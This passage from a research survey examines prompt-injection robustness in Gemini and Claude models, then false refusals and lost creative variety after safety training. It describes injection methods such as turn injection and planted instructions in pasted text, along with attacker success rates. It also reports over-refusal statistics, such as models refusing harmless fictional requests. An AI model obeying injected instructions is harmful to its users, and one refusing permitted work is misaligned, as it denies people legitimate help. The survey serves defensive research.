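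Fine-tuning lowered the success rate of a fixed set of injections from 92% to 18%. The improvement was smaller when the attacks searched for new injections against the fine-tuned model, and it varied between attacks. The same attack algorithms produced the training data and the tests, so the results show that Gemini learned to resist new injections from those algorithms, but are weaker evidence about attackers who search differently.

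The evidence on lost abilities is much thinner. The only ability score that Shi and colleagues give is a rating of 1392 on LMArena, a website where people compare responses from two anonymous models. On LMArena's scale, a model that leads another by $d$ points should win a share $p$ of their comparisons, where

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

This test could have detected a fairly small loss. For example, the five-point drop that Guo and colleagues found in GPT-5-Mini's win rate corresponds to about 40 points on this scale. But detecting a loss requires a rating for the same model without the adversarial fine-tuning, and Shi and colleagues don't give one.

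The rating also combines many kinds of request, so a gain in one could hide a loss in another. Shi and colleagues give no separate scores for mathematics, coding, false refusal or creative writing.

### Rewarding new techniques in Gemini 4

According to Damianakis and Psounis, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an automated attacker that Google rewards for finding fundamentally different ways of manipulating the model, but not for rewording an old one. Rewarding variety in this way has much the same aim as RETA. Google has not published its list of techniques or how many of them the attacker covers, so outsiders can't compare its coverage with that of other attackers.

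Success alone is a poor guide, as one result from Google's report shows. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of tool-use scenarios, with 150 attempts at each, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to turn injection. Turn injection is a form of structural spoofing, which imitates the formatting of a conversation so that an outsider's text seems to come from a more trusted source.

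The general attacker broke 40% of the scenarios and the specialised one broke 64%, so in at least 24% of the scenarios a turn injection worked but the general attacker found no successful attack. A perfect general search would have found those attacks too, unless its rules excluded the technique. The general attacker probably spent most of its attempts on other ideas.

Damianakis and Psounis express the problem as an inequality. Let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios in which a model withstands the best attacks of class $c$. If a test covers only some classes $S$ out of all classes $C$, then

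$$\min_{c\in S}R_c\ \ge\ \min_{c\in C}R_c.$$

The test overstates the model's robustness unless it includes the most effective class of attack. Gemini 3.8 Flash's worst-case robustness is at most 36%. It could be lower, because an attacker who can switch techniques may break some scenarios with turn injections and others with a different technique.

The same gap affects training. If Google fine-tuned a model only on what the general attacker found, the data could contain few turn injections even though they were the more serious weakness. A reward for new techniques encourages the attacker to look for them but doesn't guarantee that it will find the best version of each. The general attacker may have tried turn injection, failed a few times and moved on. A developer probably needs to search broadly across techniques and thoroughly within each one.

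For Workspace, its email and office products, Google supplements automated attacks with specialist teams of people who simulate attacks, and it catalogues new attacks from internal and external programmes. People may notice a kind of attack that the automated attacker does not generate and its reward does not cover.

### When Claude trusted pasted text too much

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. According to Damianakis and Psounis's summary of the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic trained it to recognise injections in tool results. Early snapshots (versions saved during development) then became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes into a message.

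Suppose a user wants a summary of a suspicious email. If Claude opens the email through a mail tool, the text arrives as a tool result, and the training applies directly. If the user copies the email into the chat, the text arrives as part of the user's message. Claude may then treat an instruction in the email as something the user wants, even though the user didn't write it and may not have noticed it.

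A likely explanation is that the model learned to judge an instruction by its location. If every injection in the training data is in a tool result and every instruction in a user message is genuine, the model can score well by distrusting tools and trusting users. The instruction hierarchy encourages the same shortcut because it ranks user messages above tool output. In terms of the worst-case objective, the set of allowed perturbations $\Delta(x)$ included changes to tool results but not to pasted text.

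Better training data would include injections in pasted text, but the right response to them is harder to define. A user who pastes a colleague's list of edits wants Claude to follow the pasted instructions when asking it to make the edits, but not when asking for a summary of the list. Training Claude to ignore every instruction in pasted text would make it worse at ordinary tasks. The data would need examples of both kinds of request, much as Guo and colleagues paired forbidden requests with harmless ones that looked similar.

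Anthropic found the problem before release, but it partly remains in the released model. *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic's guide for developers, lists the handling of pasted text as one of the ways the model behaves differently from Opus 5. If the model follows instructions inside pasted text, Anthropic advises developers to mark that text within the user's message.

Marking pasted text is similar to spotlighting, which adaptive attacks can usually defeat. It may work better with Opus 5.5, because the model has already learned to distrust text from outside sources and the marks mainly need to identify that text. But it depends on the developer's software detecting what the user pasted, and on the model using the marks. Damianakis and Psounis cite interpretability research that found models can represent injected text in a user's style as if the user had written it, even inside the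 tags that mark tool output. The more strongly a model did this, the more likely the attack was to succeed.

### What Anthropic's own tests cover

The released Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test in the system card. In the same summary, Anthropic warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. A model can therefore score well on a set of injection tests and still have a weakness that those tests don't cover.

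According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack worked against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. This is strong evidence of robustness, but it doesn't rule out rare failures. If 2% of such scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of 129 would still contain no vulnerable ones about 7% of the time. In a broader Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

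Damianakis and Psounis note that Anthropic and Google both replay fixed attacks from Gray Swan's public competition. Most of these attacks were not written for the newest models, so a low score partly measures how well old attacks transfer. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that fixed datasets "can provide a false sense of security". It therefore also uses adaptive attackers for coding and computer use, and gives them more knowledge of the scenario and more attempts than a real attacker would probably have.

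In Anthropic's tests for false refusals, Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests. As a coding or computer-use agent without its production safeguards, it helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and it refused malicious requests least often. Whatever made Opus 5.5 resist injections did not make it more cautious in general, but its low refusal rate for malicious requests is a safety problem.

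The system card reports gains over Opus 5 in coding, computer use, mathematics, science and long professional tasks. These results make a large loss in those areas unlikely, but as with GPT-5.6, they can't rule out a small loss from the robustness training. Anthropic's summary doesn't report a gain in creative writing.

### Outside tests of Claude Haiku 5.5

Damianakis and Psounis provide independent evidence on a smaller Claude model, Haiku 5.5. They paired each AgentDojo user task with one randomly chosen attacker goal, which gave 97 scenarios, and ran AutoPI and three other adaptive attackers on them. The table compares Haiku with Qwen3.6-35B, the open model from their main experiment, which they tested on nearly all of AgentDojo's 949 scenarios.

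| Attacker | Qwen3.6-35B scenarios broken | Haiku 5.5 scenarios broken | Maximum attempts per Haiku scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's standard attack | 10.4% | 4.1% | 1 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 5.2% | 200 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 5.2% | 100 |
| AutoPI, trying every sub-technique | 42.9% | 6.2% | 529 |
| AutoPI, refining one strong attack | 68.2% | 6.2% | 601 |

Adaptive search made a very large difference against Qwen and almost none against Haiku. On Haiku, AutoPI's full sweep broke six scenarios (6%), compared with four for a single fixed attack. The sweep took about 44,500 attempts, or more than 7,000 per success.

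The numbers are too small to rank the attackers. AutoPI's reported advantage of 20% to 50% over the others amounts to only one or two scenarios. Allowing for random variation alone, Haiku's six failures out of 97 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3% to 13%.

The remaining failures may be due more to the scenarios than to clever attacks. AutoDojo, the fourth adaptive attacker, ran on 57 of the scenarios and succeeded in four. All four successful attacks used the same text, which stated the attacker's goal with no disguise or pressure. The standard attack also succeeded in four of those 57. In these cases, Haiku may have mistaken the injected instruction for a normal part of the user's task, and better recognition of manipulation techniques would not necessarily help.

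Haiku may also resist some injections because it refuses harmful requests from anyone. If it would not send a phishing link when the user asked for it, an injection with that goal will fail even if Haiku mistakes it for the user's request. Damianakis and Psounis estimated how often Qwen could complete the attacker's task when the user requested it directly. A similar estimate for Haiku would help separate resistance to injection from ordinary refusal.

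AutoPI used Qwen3.6-35B to write its injections, and a stronger attacker might find more that work. It also attacked only through text that the agent retrieves, so it didn't test Haiku for the weakness to pasted text that Anthropic found in Opus 5.5. Still, Haiku did far better than many published defences. Nasr and colleagues got past spotlighting and Meta SecAlign at least 95% of the time, though with different attackers and budgets.

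Damianakis and Psounis also tested Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, three systems that restrict what an agent can do. They placed each one around Qwen3.6-35B and replayed injections that had worked against the unprotected model in 351 scenarios. Only 2.6% to 8.3% worked again, depending on the system, but benign utility fell by 18 to 32 points. The attacker did not adapt its injections to the defences, so success rates could be higher against an attacker that does.

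## False refusals and lost abilities after robustness training

Academic groups have tested smaller models before and after robustness training, a comparison that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic haven't published for their latest models. The trained models usually score about as well on knowledge tests, but they refuse many more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and some get noticeably worse at conversation.

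### Tests for false refusal

Everyday requests rarely trigger a refusal, so tests for false refusal use harmless prompts that look dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 of these, written by hand, with 25 for each of ten types. One prompt asks for the best way to blow up a fake hospital in a film the user is directing. Other types use violent words figuratively or ask for a fictional character's private details. *XSTest* also includes 200 harmful prompts that closely match the harmless ones, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

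With Meta's original system message, Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts set in safe contexts such as films and games. Without the system message, it fully refused only 14% of all the safe prompts, so the rate depends on the system message as well as on training. Röttger and colleagues think the models react too strongly to particular words.

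Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) generated the prompts for *OR-Bench* automatically. A model with few safeguards wrote harmful requests, then rewrote each one into five that should be harmless but still likely to provoke a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models refused. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89).

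Some harmful prompts get past the vote. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful, 1.8% of the accepted ones would be. That would be 1,440 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. The true share is lower, because fewer than 10% were harmful before the vote. But models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts than harmless ones, so some refusals in the hard subset may still be correct.

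OR-Bench can't show whether a model refuses fiction. Its test prompts were made by a model that rewrote harmful requests, and because that model kept turning them into stories, the researchers instructed it to avoid fictional framing. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) and *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) both use OR-Bench to check adversarially trained models for false refusals, so a low rate in either paper doesn't show that a model will still help with a crime novel.

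### Robustness gained and abilities lost

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of adversarial training in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. CAT shifts a prompt's embeddings, latent adversarial training (LAT) shifts the hidden states, and MixAT combines embedding shifts with GCG suffixes. Their own method, DAT, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. They give the model a harmful response, and it fills in prompts that could have led to it. They then run CAT on the 16 most effective prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours.

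In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that rewords harmful requests. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse the rewordings that worked.

The table shows scores before and after training. For Hu and colleagues, the attack column gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests for which at least one of five attacks succeeded. For Markasserithodi and colleagues, it gives the average harmfulness of responses under five attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. PAIR is the only attack used in both papers.

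| Study and base model | Training | Attacks | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, Llama 3 8B | CAT | 100% → 88% | 66.0% → 46.4% | MMLU 63.8 → 63.7 |
| Hu, Llama 3 8B | LAT | 100% → 94% | 66.0% → 44.4% | MMLU 63.8 → 61.9 |
| Hu, Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 100% → 77% | 66.0% → 45.6% | MMLU 63.8 → 61.2 |
| Hu, Llama 3 8B | DAT | 100% → 36% | 66.0% → 46.4% | MMLU 63.8 → 63.9 |
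| Hu, Qwen2.5 14B | CAT | 100% → 93% | 74.8% → 54.4% | MMLU 78.9 → 78.7 |
| Hu, Qwen2.5 14B | MixAT | 100% → 75% | 74.8% → 38.8% | MMLU 78.9 → 77.8 |
| Hu, Qwen2.5 14B | DAT | 100% → 18% | 74.8% → 46.4% | MMLU 78.9 → 77.3 |
| Markasserithodi, Llama 3.1 8B | CHASE | 0.48 → 0.27 | not given → 44.4% | MT-Bench 7.42 → 5.50 |

In Hu and colleagues' tests, adversarial training lowered MMLU scores by at most 2.6 points, but the share of safe XSTest prompts that the models answered fell by 20 to 36 points. MMLU scores alone would not have revealed this increase in false refusals.

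On Llama 3 8B, DAT's large lead in robustness comes mostly from one attack, which uses a diffusion model to write prompts in the same way that DAT creates its training data. The other four attacks each succeeded no more than 15% of the time after CAT, LAT, MixAT or DAT, and DAT was no better against them than MixAT. It's still encouraging that DAT protected this model against one more kind of attack without causing more false refusals than CAT. Increasing the number of diffusion-written prompts from one to 16 per behaviour also left the model's XSTest score roughly unchanged. On Qwen2.5 14B, however, the extra protection came with more false refusals. The model answered 46.4% of the safe XSTest prompts after DAT, compared with 54.4% after CAT.

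Some of the false refusals may arise because Hu and colleagues, for both CAT and DAT, removed the cut-offs that Xhonneux and colleagues had added to stop CAT from pushing the model ever further towards refusal. They did this because it improved robustness. They rely instead on a penalty that keeps the model's responses to ordinary conversations close to what they were before. With a different balance between this penalty and the attacks, DAT answered almost as many safe XSTest prompts as the original Llama 3 8B, but it was only about as robust to the diffusion attack as the earlier methods, which that attack had beaten at least 77% of the time.

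The CHASE model refused none of 100 ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and Markasserithodi and colleagues describe its helpfulness on such requests as completely preserved. But its training data included other Alpaca requests, and it refused more than half of the safe XSTest prompts. Its conversation score fell by nearly two points out of ten, mostly in mathematics, science and the humanities, while coding was largely unaffected. Two more rounds of attack and training lowered the average harmfulness score to 0.12, but the researchers report no conversation or XSTest scores for those rounds.

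Other papers report much lower rates of false refusal. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* found that its models refused at most 0.1% of MMLU questions, but few MMLU questions resemble attacks. *Moving the Safety Barrier* (2026), which presents a safety training method for resisting attackers with access to a model's internals, used XSTest. Its version of Qwen2.5 7B refused 95.0% of the unsafe prompts and only 4.8% of the safe ones. This shows that a model can separate the two kinds of prompt well, but XSTest's unsafe prompts are plain requests, so the result doesn't show whether the model can do so under attack.

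### Learning to refuse a fictional frame

Adversarial training can cause false refusals when attacks share a feature with innocent requests. Without being given jailbreak templates, the CHASE attacker learned to reword harmful requests using invented stories, personas and hypothetical scenarios. The defender then trained to refuse these rewordings. Its training data also included ordinary Alpaca requests, but the researchers did not add harmless requests with the same fictional frames. The defender could therefore do well in training by treating a fictional frame as a reason to refuse.

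The XSTest results fit this explanation. The CHASE model answered 96% of the questions about public figures' details, 76% of those asking for definitions and 68% of those about historical events. But it answered only 16% of the questions about fictional characters' private details and 8% of the 25 questions set in games, films and other safe contexts.

Fiction can't explain all of the refusals, because the model also answered only 28% of the questions with a harmless target, such as killing weeds, and 24% of those with figurative language. Markasserithodi and colleagues group these with the fictional prompts, but a question about weeds has no fictional frame. The model may have become more sensitive to violent words. The researchers give no XSTest scores for the original Llama 3.1 8B, so some of the refusals may also predate the training.

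They argue that the refusals are a strength, since fictional framing is what most real jailbreaks use. They cite a finding that 98% of jailbreak prompts collected from users involve some kind of pretence. That doesn't mean that most requests involving pretence are jailbreaks. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, and that 5% of the other prompts involve fiction. The number of innocent fictional requests for every jailbreak that uses pretence would then be

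$$\frac{0.999\times0.05}{0.001\times0.98}\approx 51.$$

The CHASE model refused 23 of the 25 harmless questions about games and other safe contexts, but a standard set of hand-written role-play jailbreaks still succeeded against it 27.8% of the time.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested the mechanism more directly, though with ordinary safety training on a fixed set of harmful requests. A request for help making a fake testimonial video contains harmless parts, such as "Can you help me" and the making of a video. If the model learns to refuse the whole request, it may come to associate these parts with refusal. The training loss is

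$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\sum_i \ell(x_h^i,y_r^i)+(1-\alpha)\sum_j \ell(x_b^j,y_a^j),$$

where the first sum pairs harmful prompts $x_h$ with refusals $y_r$, and the second pairs harmless prompts $x_b$ with helpful answers $y_a$. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and change as little else as possible. Before training, a version of Llama 3 8B without safeguards refused 3.6% of the resulting harmless prompts. After training on harmful prompts alone ($\alpha=1$), it refused all of them. Adding ordinary Alpaca requests to the training data ($\alpha=0.2$) lowered the refusal rate only to 71%. The model refused harmless prompts less often when they resembled the training prompts less closely, down to 45% for the loosest paraphrases. This is what one would expect if it had learned to refuse in response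 to the harmless parts of the training prompts.

### Refusing fiction and writing it badly

A model can fail a novelist by refusing to write a villain or by writing an unconvincing one, and a test for refusals detects only the refusal. There is little direct evidence about either problem in adversarially trained models. R2D2's refusal to tell a story is one example. XSTest includes questions about films and games, but most of them ask for information rather than fiction.

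Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested the quality of villain role-play in commercial and open models. They chose 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels, from heroes to villains. The prompt asks the model to perform as an expert actor and supplies a character profile and a scene. A judge model lists every point where the performance departs from the character and rates its severity from 1 to 5. The score is

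$$S=5-0.5D-0.1D_m+0.15T,$$

where $D$ is the total severity, $D_m$ is the severity of the worst departure, and $T$ is the number of turns the character speaks.

The average score was 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for selfish ones and 2.62 for villains. Under this formula, the 0.59 gap between heroes and villains amounts to about one more minor departure per performance. Models had particular trouble portraying deceit and manipulation, and often replaced them with crude aggression.

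Yi and colleagues blame safety training, but they didn't compare any model before and after it. The largest drop came between flawed characters and selfish ones, who don't have to do anything a safety policy forbids. That could mean training a model to be agreeable makes selfishness hard to play, which would have little to do with refusal. Villains may also be harder to write, or rarer in the training text. They made up only 2.6% of the characters in the collection the researchers drew from.

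A model that writes well can still refuse harmless creative work. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tests AI tools on designing interactive stories. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came second for average quality, with 3.91 against 4.01 for Claude Opus 5. But Fable 5 refused four harmless creative prompts, even after several attempts, because a safety filter classified them as forbidden cybersecurity content. A developer can adjust a filter like this without retraining the model, so the refusals are not evidence that training damaged its writing.

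None of these studies tested poetry, and none compared a model's fiction before and after adversarial training. There is fairly good evidence that such training can make a model refuse fictional requests, but only indirect evidence that it makes a model write fiction badly.

### Adding harmless requests that look like attacks

If a model learns to refuse a fictional frame because only attacks use it, developers can add harmless requests with the same frame to the training data. *WildTeaming at Scale* did this in 2024 with WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompts and responses. Its prompts are either harmful or harmless, and worded either plainly or like an attack, which gives four types. The plain harmless prompts, such as a question about eliminating bacteria when preparing raw sushi, resemble dangerous ones. A language model creates the attack-like prompts, both harmful and harmless,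 by rewriting plain ones with two to seven tactics from real users' jailbreaks. The dataset pairs harmful prompts with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on ordinary instructions and different parts of this dataset. The jailbreaks did not come from a search against that model, so this is closer to safety training on varied attacks than to adversarial training proper. The first two columns of figures use new prompts made the same way as the training data, and the last uses jailbreaks written by people.

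| Safety data added | Jailbreaks that worked | Attack-like harmless prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Human-written jailbreaks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% | 66.0% |
| Plain prompts only | 57.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% | 43.7% |
| Harmful prompts only | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| All four types | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 14.0% |

Training on harmful prompts alone made the model refuse more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Adding such harmless prompts to the training data nearly eliminated these refusals and let only slightly more of the dataset's own jailbreaks succeed. But protection against human-written jailbreaks improved, perhaps because the model could no longer rely on superficial features of the attacks.

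XSTest would have missed most of the problem, since refusal rates on it differed by only about one percentage point between the last two models. Its short, plain questions don't resemble elaborate jailbreaks, so a developer who trains on attacks framed as fiction needs a test with harmless requests framed the same way.

Training on WildJailbreak had little effect on conversational ability. The model trained on all four types of WildJailbreak data had a higher MT-Bench score than the model trained without safety data (6.29 against 5.84) and a slightly lower win rate on AlpacaEval, another test of responses to instructions (74.6% against 75.9%).

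Xue and colleagues found that a few closely matched examples can do more than many general ones. They replaced about 22,000 Alpaca requests with 248 harmless versions of their own harmful training prompts. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Harmless data in training | School maths questions refused | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
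| 22,000 Alpaca requests | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched requests | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

With the matched requests, the model again answered almost all of the school mathematics questions, but it also answered a few more harmful requests. The model still refused well over half of the hard OR-Bench prompts, far more than before safety training. Xue and colleagues detect refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the rates are approximate, but detection errors can't explain such a large difference between the two datasets.

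### Rewarding a safe and useful answer

Matched examples still teach a model to choose between answering and refusing. OpenAI's safe completion method, which it used for GPT-5, also rewards answers in between. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain, the model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each response by

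$$r=h\cdot s,$$

where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer with $s=0$ earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but has a low $h$, so it earns little.

A full answer to a harmless request earns the highest reward, so the model has a reason not to refuse. If a novelist asks for a scene in which a chemist makes a poison, the model could write the scene without a workable recipe. The judge would have to recognise the scene's value, since giving a low helpfulness score to any answer without the recipe would remove much of the benefit.

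Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion training by comparing two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. People compared the two versions' responses to 2,000 real prompts related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

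These gains don't lead directly to fewer false refusals. In a separate automatic evaluation, helpfulness on a four-point scale rose by more than one point for malicious prompts but only slightly for harmless ones. For malicious prompts, offering an alternative scores higher than a bare refusal. The prompts covered topics such as crime, hate speech and erotic content, and the study gives no separate results for fiction.

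Safe completion is a form of general safety training, and this comparison doesn't test whether it reduces the side effects of adversarial training. It could plausibly help, because the defender would no longer have to refuse outright to score well against a jailbreak. GPT-Red's jailbreak training already gives credit for a safe partial answer, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of training with and without that credit.

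### The safety tax and the choice of objective

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, may lose some of their reasoning ability in safety training. *Safety Tax* (2025) trained a model to reason and then trained it to refuse harmful requests. The first stage made the model less safe, and the second restored its safety but made its reasoning worse. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers saw the same pattern when they compared two safety datasets, as the one that made a model safer also did more damage to its general abilities.

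That survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) gives a more useful definition, which leaves open whether there is a loss at all. If $\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0)$ is reasoning performance before safety training and $\mathcal{J}_r(\theta)$ is performance afterwards, the change is

$$\Delta_r=\mathcal{J}_r(\theta)-\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0).$$

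Robustness training has reduced an ability only if $\Delta_r$ is negative. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with adversarial prompts and found no such loss on difficult science and mathematics questions, so the loss isn't inevitable.

The form of the safety examples seems to matter. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability. It also describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning.

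Conversely, training a model for a useful skill can make it easier to jailbreak. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied whether this depends on the training objective (the quantity that training minimises). They fine-tuned models on harmless mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity data with six objectives. They did not use adversarial or safety training, although some of the objectives included a safety component.

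The objectives gave similar robustness with little training but diverged with more. Inoculation prompting inserts requests for bad behaviour into some of the training prompts so that the model associates such behaviour with being asked for it. With this method, after 800,000 tokens of school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.5% in mathematics and jailbreaks succeeded 9.3% of the time. With ORPO, which combines ordinary fine-tuning with a comparison between good and bad responses, jailbreaks succeeded slightly less often, at 8.7%, but the mathematics score was much lower, at 60.0%.

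Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the training objective becomes a primary driver of robustness as the amount of training increases, but their averages support this only weakly. Averaged across all amounts of mathematics training, jailbreaks succeeded 6.8% of the time with ORPO, 8.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 10.1% with inoculation prompting. The highest rate, 11.5%, came from training with a penalty for drifting from the original model, which they describe as limiting vulnerability. On the other three subjects, the six objectives' rates were too close to rank.

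ORPO also had an advantage in its training data. The researchers used unsafe responses as its bad examples, which provided information about safety that the data for ordinary fine-tuning lacked. To separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, they would need to give every method the same safety examples.

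## Creative variety after training: what has been measured

A model can answer every harmless request and score well in exams but still write much the same story each time someone asks for one. Researchers who compared sets of responses found that post-training makes responses much more alike. Their experiments cover ordinary post-training, so they give only indirect evidence about adversarial training.

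### Originality, quality and output diversity

Originality is how unusual a response is compared with what other writers would produce. Quality is how well the response is written and how well it fits the request. Both describe a single response, whereas output diversity describes a set of responses to the same prompt.

Suppose two models each write ten stories from one prompt, and readers score every story out of 10. The first model gets a 9 each time, but all ten stories are about a clockmaker who discovers that his apprentice is his son. The second model averages 7 and uses ten different plots. The first has higher quality and the second has higher output diversity. If few other writers would have thought of the clockmaker plot, the first model could also score well on originality. Someone who wants one story would do better with the first model, but a novelist looking for ideas would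 get more from the second.

*CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) gives a real example of such repetition. Three stories that Llama 3.1 8B wrote about the only person who remembers yesterday all opened with "I woke up to an eerie silence".

Most studies measure output diversity with embeddings that represent the meaning of a whole response. One common measure is the average distance between the embeddings of two responses to the same prompt. Another is the Vendi score, which estimates how many different responses a set really contains:

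$$V=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big).$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between the responses, with each entry divided by the number of responses. If all the responses are identical, $V=1$, and if $n$ responses have nothing in common, $V=n$. Suppose seven of ten stories share one plot and the other three share another. If stories with the same plot count as identical and the two plots count as unrelated, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.7 and 0.3, and $V\approx1.8$.

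Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measure variety without embeddings, using how well the responses to a prompt predict one another. They give a language model all but one of the responses and calculate how unlikely the model rates the last one. A repeated plot is easy to predict, so it scores low. Random gibberish would always score high, so they multiply the result by a measure of how plausible each response is on its own. On sets of texts that people had written to be either varied or similar, this score distinguished the two with up to 84.6% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for the best embedding measure.

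Sahu and colleagues measure differences in plot directly, which neither of the previous two approaches does. They use a language model to reduce each story to a graph of characters, places and events, and then to estimate how many changes would turn one graph into another. Two stories that differ only in their characters' names get a distance of zero.

### Llama 2 before and after human feedback

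*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared Llama 2 7B before any post-training with the chat version that Meta trained on human feedback. Both models are now old, but the experiments show clearly what the loss of variety looks like.

In the first experiment, each model invented 100 customers and wrote a product review for each. The base model's customers ranged in age from under 10 to nearly 70 and covered all 16 types in a popular personality test. The chat model's customers were all between 28 and 35, nearly all women, and covered six types. Almost all its reviews were extremely positive. The base model's customers weren't representative of real ones either, since about 80% were men.

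The second experiment used 200 continuations of the words "Grace Hopper was". The average similarity between two continuations, measured by the words they used, was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model, whose continuations fell into four clusters. Mohammadi then took one of the chat model's usual descriptions and changed "She was" to "She was not". Within a few words, the model returned to one of its usual descriptions.

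The third experiment measured the entropy of each model's choice of the next token. For the five likeliest tokens, with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_5$, it is

$$H=-\sum_{j=1}^{5}p_j\log_2 p_j.$$

The base model's average uncertainty was 1.48 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 2.8 equally likely tokens. The chat model's average was 0.96 bits, equivalent to about 1.9 tokens.

Mohammadi blames reinforcement learning from human feedback, but Meta had also fine-tuned the chat model on examples, and the experiments don't separate the two. Each experiment used a single task, so the size of the effect could be quite different for other prompts.

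### Randomness, games and poetry

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions. One is Meta's own, and the other three come from Tulu 3, an open recipe for post-training. Of those three, one was fine-tuned on examples, one was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and one went through the full recipe. DPO makes the responses that people or models preferred more likely than the ones they rejected.

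When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models picked 7 far too often. By a standard measure, their answers were roughly ten or more times as far from a uniform distribution as the base models' answers. They did better when asked for ten numbers at once, probably because the earlier numbers were in their context. But they avoided repeats, while ten truly random picks usually include about three.

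West and Potts also had the models play two games that reward unpredictability. The opponent could see the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. Scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A perfectly random player would score 0 at rock paper scissors and about 71 at hide and seek. For the poetry contests, people compared four-line poems on four topics, and each model wrote five per topic. The table shows results for the 70-billion-parameter models.

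| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek | Most original poem | Most pleasant poem | Preferred poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Tulu, fine-tuned on examples | −21.3 | 6.2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
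| Meta's version | −50.1 | −38.0 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The games show a large loss of unpredictability, but that isn't the same as a loss of creativity, because random results such as die rolls are unpredictable without being creative.

The poems are more relevant evidence, but four contests are very few. If the three models were equally good, one of them would still win all four originality contests about 4% of the time. The contests also picked only the single best poem, which favours an erratic model that writes some very strange poems and many poor ones. The base model may therefore not have been more original on average.

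People's preferences in the poetry ratings may explain the loss. Across the contests, these preferences had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Training a model on such preferences would teach it to write pleasant poems without encouraging originality.

### Which stage removes the variety

Most post-training has three stages: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The Olmo models are useful for studying these stages because their developers publish a copy of the model after each one.

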